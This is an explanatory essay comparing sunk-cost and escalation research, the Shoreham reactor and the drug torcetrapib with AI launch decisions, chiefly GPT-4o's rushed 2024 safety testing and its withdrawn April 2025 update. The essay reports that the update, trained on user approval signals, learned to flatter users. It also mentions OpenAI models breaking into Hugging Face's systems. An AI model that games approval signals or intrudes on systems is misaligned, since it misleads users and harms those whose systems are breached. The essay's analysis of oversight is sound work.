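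Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out of their replication because writing might also improve people's memory of the facts. But explaining a choice may be part of what commits a person to it, and executives who approve a training run have usually explained their reasons to many people.

FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022 in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a study with plans registered in advance, found "partial support" for Staw's findings.

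The evidence that money alone has an effect is no more consistent. In *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy* (Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues, 2007), people played a computer game in which they dug for treasure on an island and could pay to move to another. If sunk costs matter, players should stay longer on islands that cost more to reach. The researchers tried eleven variations, including changes to the display and to how players learned what an island held, and found a "surprisingly small" effect that barely changed with any of them.

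Białek and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral that found opposite effects in the same people. Participants honored sunk costs when answering questions about imaginary situations but did the reverse in a task that measured their behavior. Invested effort may not affect decisions any more reliably than invested money. Bogdanov (2026) recounts that an apparent sunk-cost effect from mental work disappeared in a series of direct replications. This is a reason to be careful with the idea that engineers push for release because they have worked so hard on a model.

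Some results do support the sunk-cost effect. Białek and colleagues mention a successful replication from 2021 and evidence from penny auctions, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the product.

### What the pooled studies add

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 samples from experiments and other studies that varied how much money people had already spent. They measured the effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. It was 0.50 overall and 0.44 for decisions about continuing a project. An effect of 0.44 means the average person who has already invested is keener to go on than about two-thirds of people who haven't. The aircraft question, the best-known demonstration, has an effect of about 1.9, roughly four times the average.

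For decisions about continuing a project, effects still varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.8 after Roth and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age and type of study. That is nearly twice the average effect, so although most studies found a positive effect, a new situation could easily show none or a reversed one. Unpublished studies that found no effect are unlikely to account for the whole average. Roth and colleagues calculated that it would take 148 of them to bring it down to 0.2.

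Several of their other findings bear on a company that has just finished training a model:

- The effect was stronger when a long time had passed between the first investment and the later decision. For tickets and other things that people had already bought, it faded with time.
- Training in economics gave no significant protection. Arkes and Blumer had also found none among students whose teacher had covered sunk costs that same term. Executives who can define the fallacy may still commit it.
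- Students showed a larger effect than other people when deciding about projects, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.
- Studies that didn't rely on imaginary scenarios found larger effects on project decisions, which is the opposite of what the treasure game suggests. There were few of them.

Roth and colleagues also warn that researchers have often confused the effect of money spent with the effect of being nearly finished, the same problem as in the aircraft story. They treat their figures as net effects that may include other influences.

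### Four kinds of cause

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 35 years of research on why people keep investing in failing projects. Researchers commonly sort the causes into four kinds, and all four are present at an AI company with a finished model.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Its counterpart in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Project | How close the work is to completion, how large the payoff could be, whether a setback looks temporary | Training is over, revenue is weeks away, and the bad test looks like something a later update could fix |
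| Psychological | How a person deals with responsibility, loss and the fear of waste | The executive who approved the run has vouched for the model for a year |
| Social | Saving face in front of others, loyalty to a group | The company has announced a date, and colleagues and rivals are watching |
| Organizational | Budgets, routines, jobs and internal politics that depend on the project | Sales staff have targets, customers have contracts, and the company has leased computers to run the model |

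According to Roth and colleagues, Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross argued that escalation grows out of many small influences, none of which would be enough alone. This fits the company with the late test quite well, since everyone there could lean the same way without anyone being badly biased.

People can also create these pressures on purpose. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents could organize. By the time they challenged the license, he said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground." He was counting on other people to honor sunk costs. An AI executive who announces a launch date before the safety tests are complete could create similar pressure, intentionally or not.

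The laboratory evidence covers the four kinds of cause very unevenly. In a few minutes, a researcher can make a student feel responsible for a decision or tell them that a project is 90% complete, but can't reproduce the pressure from a company's sales department. The claim about AI companies rests largely on organizational momentum, which these experiments test least.

### When a language model makes the decision

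*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* gave versions of Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in 6,500 trials. In the first 2,000, the model acted alone as the executive. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

| First choice and its result | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker's own choice, which failed | about $13 million | $4.65 million |
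| Someone else's choice, which failed | about $9 million | $5.18 million |
| The decision-maker's own choice, which recovered | about $9 million | $14.41 million |
| Someone else's choice, which recovered | about $8 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from failure and was slightly harsher when the failure was its own. That looks more sensible than the students' behavior, but Staw's experiment is well known, and the model may have recognized it.

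In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. After bad results, it never supported a plan to reinvest in the failing division. But it supported moving the money to the other division in only 63 of 500 trials. Since it rejected nearly everything, its opposition to reinvesting doesn't show that it gave good advice.

Discussion changed the results. In 500 trials, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. They escalated 46.2% of the time when one was in charge and the other only advised, and 99.2% of the time when they were equals. But the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the average share going to Consumer Products as 46.2% in one group and 99.2% in the other, yet 48.7% overall, although two groups of almost equal size would average about 73%. Someone should repeat this part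 of the study before anyone relies on it.

In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a vice president of finance who had championed a declining division for over two decades. The character owned stock options tied to that division, feared for his job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. The study has no version without these pressures, so it can't show which of them mattered. The stock options also make the result hard to interpret, since a selfish executive could sensibly favor the division his own wealth depended on.

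An AI company could easily ask one of its own models whether the evidence supports a launch. The study didn't test release decisions, and newer models may behave differently. But if its pattern holds, the advice would depend on how the company framed the question. The same model might recommend waiting if it saw only the test results, but launching if it was told to act as the product chief's long-serving deputy. Asking several copies to discuss the decision until they agree would add little assurance and might make the advice worse.

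### From students to a board

A board deciding on a finished model differs from these students in ways that could make it either more or less likely to escalate. Directors have experience, advisers and real money at stake. They also face pressures that last for months, whereas Meyer (2012) points out in *Early termination of failing projects* that most escalation experiments describe one simple project at one moment. Roth and colleagues found only three samples of people who were not students and knew economics well. In newer work, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers. They found that a manager's earlier mistakes influence later escalation, and that having persisted with a failing project has a different effect from having abandoned a promising one too soon. If that carries over to AI companies, one that regretted shelving a model would approach its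 next decision differently from one that launched a bad model.

A more serious difference is that the projects in Staw's task and the aircraft story are failing commercially, so stopping is better for the company. A finished AI model with dangerous abilities may still be profitable to launch, as the release inequality showed, and none of these experiments tests that situation. They can suggest that past investment makes people more hopeful about a project and less willing to drop it, but they can't show how much this influences a real launch decision compared with expected profit.

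The experiments give some reason to think a board would be less biased by past spending than the executives below it. Directors who didn't choose the project resemble Staw's students who inherited someone else's division. But they aren't fully detached from it, because boards approve budgets and often hired the executive who is asking to launch. People also honor other people's investments. In one experiment that Białek and colleagues describe, people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake when someone else had put time, effort and money into baking it. Leaving the decision to the board would probably reduce the influence of past spending without removing it.

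## Two costly projects stopped at the end: the Shoreham reactor and the drug torcetrapib

Real companies have creditors, regulators and neighbors, which the laboratory studies leave out. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), which supplied electricity to about a million customers east of New York City, finished a nuclear plant at Shoreham in 1984 but never ran it commercially. In 2006 the drug company Pfizer abandoned a heart drug called torcetrapib in its last stage of testing. Both companies had already spent enormous sums, but LILCO took about five years to give up its plant, while Pfizer dropped its drug in about a day.

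### Shoreham: costs and warnings

Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied Shoreham because almost all earlier research on escalation had concerned individuals rather than organizations. LILCO announced the project in 1966 with an estimate of $75 million, and the cost rose to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years.

Court records give other starting points. According to the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo* (1991), LILCO conceived a 540-megawatt plant in 1965 at a cost of $124 million. By 1969, according to the federal appeals ruling in *County of Suffolk v. Long Island Lighting Company* (2d Cir. 1990), the company was promising 820 megawatts for $217 million, with the plant running by May 1975. The final cost was $5.5 billion, about 25 times the 1969 estimate, while general prices only roughly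 tripled over the period.

LILCO had plenty of warning. The plant was still years from completion when its target date of May 1975 passed. The Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania followed in March 1979, and that June about 18,000 people demonstrated at the Shoreham site. LILCO kept building even after Suffolk County, where the plant stood, concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate residents safely in an emergency.

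It could have done so without committing the sunk-cost fallacy. Suppose a plant will be worth $1.5 billion when finished, and the engineers say another $1 billion will complete it. The company should pay. If the money runs out and the engineers again say $1 billion, it should pay again, because the first billion is gone either way. After five rounds the company has spent $5 billion on a plant worth $1.5 billion, and each decision was correct if the forecast was. This doesn't explain why anyone still believed the forecast in the fifth round. One possible reason is that people rate a project's chances higher once they have invested in it, as Arkes and Blumer's students did.

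### Which causes mattered when

Ross and Staw concluded that Shoreham supported a "temporal model" of escalation, in which the main causes change as a project ages. The project's own economics come first, then psychological and social causes, and finally organizational ones. The court records fit that order fairly well.

In the 1960s LILCO wanted cheap, reliable power for a growing suburb, and at $75 million or even $217 million, the Shoreham plant looked like a sensible way to get it.

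By the mid-1970s LILCO's executives had also publicly committed themselves to the plant. Utilities normally charge customers only for plants that are producing electricity, but from 1974 LILCO asked the state's Public Service Commission to let it raise rates partly to cover Shoreham's construction. At the commission's hearings, LILCO's witnesses testified under oath about the plant's progress and its likely opening date. The same people stayed in charge for years. Charles Pierce, a senior vice-president and then president between 1974 and 1977, chaired the board until 1984. Wilfred Uhl, a senior vice-president from 1974, was president from 1978 to 1984. They were in roughly the same position as Staw's students who had picked the failing division themselves, but their promises were also on the public record.

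The rate increases also shifted part of the project's cost to customers. A company that can do this before a project works has less reason to ask whether to continue.

After 1984 the pressure was mostly organizational. Both men had gone, but their successors kept trying to open the plant. Carrying it cost about $30 million a month, which at a steady rate would come to well over $1 billion by early 1989. A company of LILCO's size could hardly write off $5.5 billion without help and survive, so even a new chief executive with no pride invested in Shoreham had strong reasons to want it open.

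### How the plant closed

The decision to close Shoreham came from outside LILCO. In 1986 Governor Mario Cuomo and the state legislature agreed on a law that declared LILCO's decisions to start and continue building the plant "imprudent" and created a public body, the Long Island Power Authority. The authority could acquire LILCO's shares or assets by negotiation, a public offer to shareholders or compulsory purchase, but first it had to determine that customers' rates would not rise as a result. If it acquired Shoreham, it had to close the plant, and the law barred it from running any nuclear facility.

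That still didn't produce a quick exit. Negotiations failed in 1988, and so did the authority's offer for LILCO's shares.

Meanwhile Suffolk County had sued, alleging that LILCO had repeatedly given the commission false testimony about Shoreham's construction and opening date. In December 1988 a jury found that LILCO and Uhl had committed fraud in three of the commission's proceedings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), the company could owe $1.8 billion if the judge extended the case to all its customers. The judge set the verdict aside in February 1989, ruling that the federal racketeering law the county had relied on did not apply. An appeal was still possible, and within days LILCO agreed to give customers $390 million in rate reductions over ten years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Settles Racketeering Suit* (1989), the lawsuit had threatened to bankrupt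 the utility. The Second Circuit later upheld the outcome of the judge's ruling for different reasons.

In the same month, LILCO and the governor signed the agreement that closed the plant. LILCO would sell Shoreham to the authority for $1 and pay all costs connected with it. In return, the agreement aimed to restore LILCO's investment-grade credit rating and settled related lawsuits. It also noted that the commission had approved a temporary rate increase. LILCO couldn't regain that rating with an unfunded loss of several billion dollars, so customers had to pay for much of the loss through their bills.

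An independent study commissioned by the authority found that LILCO's rates would be lower without Shoreham than with it. This is the forward-looking comparison that textbooks recommend, and it favored closing a plant that was already complete. But the authority had a stake in the answer, because the law let it go ahead only if rates would be lower.

Shoreham is some of the best evidence for the claim about momentum, since every warning before 1984 failed to stop construction. It also shows that a finished $5.5 billion product can be stopped. Ross and Staw used the ending to develop new theory about how escalation gets resolved, and the terms of the deal suggest that one factor is whether the company can survive stopping. LILCO gave up the plant when the state offered a deal that would keep the company alive. The legislature had denounced the original decision three years earlier, but that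 hadn't been enough.

### Torcetrapib and its final trial

Pfizer's experience with torcetrapib was nearly the opposite. The drug blocks a protein called CETP, which raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol that tends to be higher in people with less heart disease. A researcher told the medical news publication MDedge that such drugs raise HDL by 50% to 100%, much more than niacin, the next most effective drug. The researcher also said there had been "a lot of really high hopes for torcetrapib." Roche, Merck, AstraZeneca and Bayer were developing rival drugs.

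Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, by estimates at the time. It also needed a successor to Lipitor, its cholesterol pill, which brought in around $13 billion a year and would soon lose patent protection. On November 30, 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important drugs of a generation.

By then the drug was in a large trial called ILLUMINATE. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes how researchers randomly assigned 15,067 patients to take either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, the active ingredient in Lipitor, or atorvastatin alone. The trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting torcetrapib.

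Blinding keeps people's hopes and fears from biasing the results, but it also prevents the people running a trial from seeing whether the drug is killing anyone. Large trials therefore have an independent data and safety monitoring board, a few physicians and statisticians who review the results for each patient group during the trial. The board advises the company, which decides whether to stop the trial.

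ILLUMINATE's board also had a stop rule, a condition fixed in advance for halting the trial. The rule compared deaths from any cause between the groups and set the boundary at a *p*-value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred trials. Because the rule counted all deaths, nobody had to decide whether the drug had caused a particular one.

When the board recommended stopping, 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the other group. If the drug made no difference, each of those 133 deaths was equally likely to fall in either group, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is roughly 0.9%. For a split of 81 to 52, it would have been about 1.5%, which is above the threshold for stopping. This calculation is rougher than the survival analysis a trial uses, but it shows how little room a numerical rule leaves for discussion.

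Pfizer announced the end of the trial on December 2, 2006, the day of the board's recommendation and two days after Kindler's remarks. It dropped the whole development program that month, according to NEJM Clinician. When the stock market opened the following Monday, Pfizer lost about $20 billion in value, about 25 times what it had spent on the drug.

In the final count, 93 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 in the control group, or about 1.2% and 0.8%. A doctor with fifty patients in the trial would not have noticed the difference. At the same rate, about 4,500 more people would have died for every million taking the drug.

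Torcetrapib worked as Pfizer had designed it to, raising HDL by about 72%. A company that had tested only cholesterol would have concluded that the drug was a success. Nobody could explain the deaths. The investigators suspected the drug's effect on blood pressure, a rise in the hormone aldosterone, or the blocking of CETP itself. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients with larger increases in systolic pressure died less often than those with smaller ones. Pfizer stopped without an explanation because the rule depended only on the number of deaths.

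Pfizer deserves only limited credit for stopping torcetrapib on December 2. Once the board had reported, no regulator would have approved the drug, so Pfizer could not have recovered the $800 million by continuing, and it would have been knowingly giving patients something that appeared to kill them. Selfish managers would have stopped too. It took some discipline to set up, before anyone knew the answer, a trial big enough to find the problem and a board that Pfizer's managers could not influence. But Pfizer also had a commercial reason to do this, because it hoped to show that the drug prevented heart attacks.

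### Companies with nothing else to sell

Pfizer could also afford to lose torcetrapib because it had Lipitor and many other products, and most of its managers would keep their jobs. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, tested whether having other products to fall back on matters, using 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing in people between 1990 and 2002.

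Drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase I is small and mainly checks safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III is large. Guedj and Scharfstein cite average costs of $15.2 million for Phase I, $23.5 million for Phase II and $86.3 million for Phase III. They compared large firms with established products to "early stage" firms, which had revenue of $30 million or less and usually only one or two drugs in development.

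They argue that a manager with one drug benefits from continuing in ways shareholders don't, such as keeping a job or using expertise that is useless elsewhere. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of being worth $200 million and Phase II costs $23.5 million. The expected gain is $20 million, so shareholders lose $3.5 million on average by going ahead. A manager who would pay $5 million to keep the company open goes ahead anyway. In a large firm, a senior manager choosing between this drug and one with a 15% chance of the same payoff funds the better drug and still has a job.

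The small firms moved 61.4% of their drugs from Phase I to Phase II within two years, against 45.3% for the large firms. The extra drugs were not good ones. Tumors shrank in about 6% of patients in the small firms' Phase II trials and 12% in the large firms', and regulators eventually approved 6% of the small firms' drugs against 15%. Splitting the small firms by how much cash they held, with $30 million as the dividing line, makes the pattern starker:

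| | Large firms | Small firms with little cash | Small firms with ample cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Share reaching Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Share of those reaching Phase III within three more years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

Of the 31 drugs that cash-rich small firms pushed into Phase II, one went on to Phase III.

The cash result runs against the earlier example of an AI company that launches because it has to repay a loan. A small drug firm that is short of money must persuade new investors to pay for the next trial, and they can refuse if the drug looks weak. A firm with ample cash can afford to stop, but it also doesn't need new investors, who might have made it stop.

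Guedj and Scharfstein found little evidence that the small firms' results came from taking bigger gambles. Their drugs were about as novel as the large firms', and adjusting for novelty and market size barely changed the gap. The small firms' drugs that reached the market earned less, averaging $108 million in their third year against $204 million for the large firms' drugs, though only seven small-firm drugs got that far.

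Experience is a better rival explanation. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira found some evidence that drugs are more likely to complete Phase II when the developer knows that area of medicine well. This could explain the large firms' better results even if reluctance to quit played no part, but it less easily explains why small firms with more cash did worse than small firms with less. The gap in tumor response is also weaker than it looks. Among trials that started promptly, the unadjusted gap was 4.4 percentage points and not statistically significant. Large firms may also drop drugs for reasons unrelated to quality. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that companies choose what to advance partly on expected profit.

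In Guedj and Scharfstein's mechanism, the manager is protecting a future job rather than responding to sunk costs. This makes it evidence for organizational momentum, the part of the claim that the laboratory studies test least. If the same mechanism applies to AI, Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, should find it easier to hold back a model than OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell little else. But OpenAI and Anthropic still sell older models while a new one waits, so they aren't quite in the position of a company with a single drug.

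### Evidence, authority and losses

| | Shoreham | Torcetrapib |
|---|---|---|
| Spent before the exit | About $5.5 billion | About $800 million |
| Options left | Open the plant, keep it idle or close it | Continue the trial or stop |
| Who held the evidence | LILCO on cost and schedule; all sides, in dispute, on safety | The monitoring board |
| Who could say no | LILCO, regulators, and the state as buyer | Pfizer, advised by the board |
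| Pressure to continue | Monthly carrying costs, threat of insolvency | Lipitor's expiring patent, rivals, promises to investors |
| Who bore the loss | Customers and shareholders | Shareholders, and the trial patients who died |

The Public Service Commission depended on LILCO's own witnesses to learn how the plant was progressing, and after about three years of litigation over whether they had told the truth, no finding of fraud stood. Pfizer's managers couldn't slant the mortality figures because they didn't have them. An AI company whose staff run the safety tests and report the results is in a position much closer to LILCO's, which is why people have looked to monitoring boards as a model.

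Formal authority mattered less than one might expect. The monitoring board could only give advice, yet Pfizer followed it the same day because the evidence left no defensible alternative. New York could legally force a purchase but still took almost three years to reach an agreement.

Much of that time went to settling who would pay. Pfizer's shareholders could absorb their loss, so the company could stop without outside help. LILCO needed help, and an AI company that had borrowed heavily against future sales might too.

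### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

ILLUMINATE's board could judge torcetrapib by deaths, a measure of harm that everyone accepts, and random assignment gave it a comparison group that showed how many patients would have died anyway. AI developers mostly measure what a model can do in a test, while the harm depends on what other people later do with it. Nobody can run a trial that gives a model to a random half of the world's hackers and counts the break-ins. A company that wants a stop rule for a model therefore has to choose a substitute, such as a score on a hacking test, and its staff can then argue about whether the score reflects real harm.

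Withholding a model from customers is also a less complete stop. Nobody took torcetrapib after Pfizer dropped it, and a closed reactor generates no power, but a company can keep using a withheld model internally, and so keep part of the benefit and much of the risk.

Storing a model costs almost nothing, whereas LILCO paid $30 million a month for an idle plant. But a reactor that opens five years late can still sell electricity for decades, while a model held back for five years would be worth little. An outside body that moved as slowly as New York did would either decide long after the launch or, if it could block the launch while it deliberated, destroy most of the model's commercial value whatever it decided.

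## GPT-4o: a rushed launch in 2024 and an update withdrawn in 2025

LILCO argued over a finished plant for about five years, but in the spring of 2024 OpenAI gave its staff only about a week to run the main safety tests on GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT. It launched the model on schedule. The following April, OpenAI released a small update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, then withdrew it within days. Employees and the company have described both decisions in unusual detail.

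GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. In 2026, OpenAI delayed one finished model, GPT-6 Astra, and withheld another, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before launch.

### The launch

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a team to test its models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply the new tests. In a July 2024 Washington Post article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three anonymous people said that some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could keep the May launch date its leaders had chosen. The article also reported that testers squeezed the work into a single week despite employees' complaints, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

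OpenAI agreed with part of this. A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, told the Post that the tests took one week, which was enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed." The team had rehearsed for weeks and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars arranging human evaluators in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to read the results. A spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

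Other claims come only from anonymous sources. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* that the safety teams had nine days and worked 20 hours or more on some of them. They asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them, but this time she said the date couldn't move. Google was due to show new AI features at a conference on May 14, and OpenAI had scheduled its own event for May 13 to draw attention away. OpenAI replied that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That is hard to believe of a launch one day ahead of a rival's, but Kahn and colleagues cite no document that would settle the question.

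The most serious allegation, from one source, is that a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, its ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had said it wouldn't release any model with a high rating. The company stood by its original "medium" rating and blamed a flaw in the later tests. Outsiders can't tell who was right. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework (Fortune, 2025), so the same score would no longer count against a launch.

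Outside experts had early versions of GPT-4o to test from the beginning of March, about ten weeks before the launch, according to the system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. The rush affected the formal tests for catastrophic risk, which had to wait for the new version.

A fallback plan is the most useful detail for the claim about momentum. In April the preparedness representative agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI was therefore willing to give up its newest version to keep its launch date. Managers trying to protect the money they had spent on the model would have been more likely to delay the launch and keep the newest version. The employees in the two articles talked about the date, Google and the commercial teams, and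 none of them mentioned the cost of training.

A fixed event also changes how the loss from delay grows. In the release inequality, the loss increases with each month of waiting. If the aim was to upstage Google on May 14, though, missing that day would have caused most of the loss, and a launch on May 16 would have been almost as bad as one in June. A manager in that position has a business reason to refuse even two more days of testing.

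The plan also counts in OpenAI's favor, because it was a kind of stop rule that managers had agreed on before they saw the results. Employees expected the model to pass, and it probably wasn't very dangerous. But the rule could work only if a week was long enough to find anything alarming and the advisers had time to understand it.

The preparedness representative recalled the team saying, "Let's not do it again." Four months later OpenAI released a preview of its next major model, o1. METR had six days to test it and finished three days before the launch. Sources told Kahn and colleagues that Altman had pushed the model out over staff objections to impress investors during a funding round. Two members of the board's safety committee said that o1 had gone through rigorous evaluation and that OpenAI had delivered it safely.

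### How the April 2025 update went wrong

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the second case a week after it happened. Sycophancy here means flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they are right. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each used new post-training but no new pre-training, which is far more expensive.

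In the last part of post-training, software scores the model's answers on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, then adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

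A small shift in how training weighs its signals can be enough to make it favor flattery. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. When only the main signal counts, training favors the honest answer. When users' reactions make up 30% of the score, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. It did well in the offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality. OpenAI next ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported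 that one candidate, which staff called HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check," in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI wrote that some of these testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to flatter people and keep them talking, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

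OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch review, although its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The update had good scores and trial users liked it, but a few experts had a bad feeling about it. Managers shipped it, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

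The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some soon complained that it was calling them geniuses. When one user asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

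The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was better at math, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. Their investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for less than a week, so it can't explain most of these cases, which are a stronger reason to worry about the versions that stayed in use.

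### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch review, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even minor changes. These commitments give testers' impressions a formal role in launch decisions, but the same managers still make those decisions.

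GPT-5, released that August, was less flattering, and a Stanford team found it better at recognizing mental health problems. But commercial pressure evidently continued after the new rules. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The attached memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

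OpenAI introduced a more demanding check after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now runs alignment tests, which look for behavior the developers didn't intend, and the results can block a model before employees start using it widely.

### Past spending, routine and good numbers

OpenAI shipped the April update despite a warning, although the update cost far less than a full training run. Employees did describe the updates as a great deal of work, but the old version was still running, and OpenAI's account mentions no public launch date or rival event. A company can therefore override a warning without having spent heavily on the product, which suggests that past spending is not the main thing that makes a model hard to hold back. Large sums may still add pressure to larger launches.

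Favorable numbers seem to have mattered more, but they were less independent of the training than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which are also among the measures it uses in A/B tests. Such a test can hardly catch a model that has learned to win approval. Judging torcetrapib by cholesterol alone would have been a similar mistake. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post summarizing a Wall Street Journal article, ziyunli adds that some staff had earlier warned that relying too heavily on user signals could make the model unsafe.

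The decision to ship the update probably looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI hasn't said how often that happens. An update is also easy to reverse, which is a fair argument for shipping it and watching closely.

But waiting would also have cost little. While the old version keeps running, a delay loses only the extra income the new one would bring, perhaps for a few weeks, so even a vague warning is a good enough reason to wait. OpenAI's managers instead expected the doubters to produce evidence as solid as the user trials, which the doubters couldn't do without a test for sycophancy. Shipping was the default, which is an example of organizational momentum with very little sunk cost. Turley's team cared a great deal about how many people came back each day, though, so the managers may have thought waiting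 would cost more than that extra income.

### How long outside testers get

The GPT-4o launch date limited how much anyone could find out about the model, which also complicates the idea that companies ship dangerous models out of ignorance. Outside testers face the same problem. In April 2025 City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, compared with six months for GPT-4. In July 2026 some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now had days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

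miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access times that companies and testers have published. An AI model did much of the searching and the blogger spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute in the table is a government body, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time for testing |
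|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

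Testing time was short in 2024, grew in 2025 and then shrank again, though the later entries involve different testers. METR (2026) reported on September 1 that it had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. It also had ten with Claude Opus 5.5. Some testers have lost time, as Axios reported, but others haven't. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 came close, since METR first got access four weeks before its launch.

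*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behavior, declined to give a formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute couldn't check that OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked.

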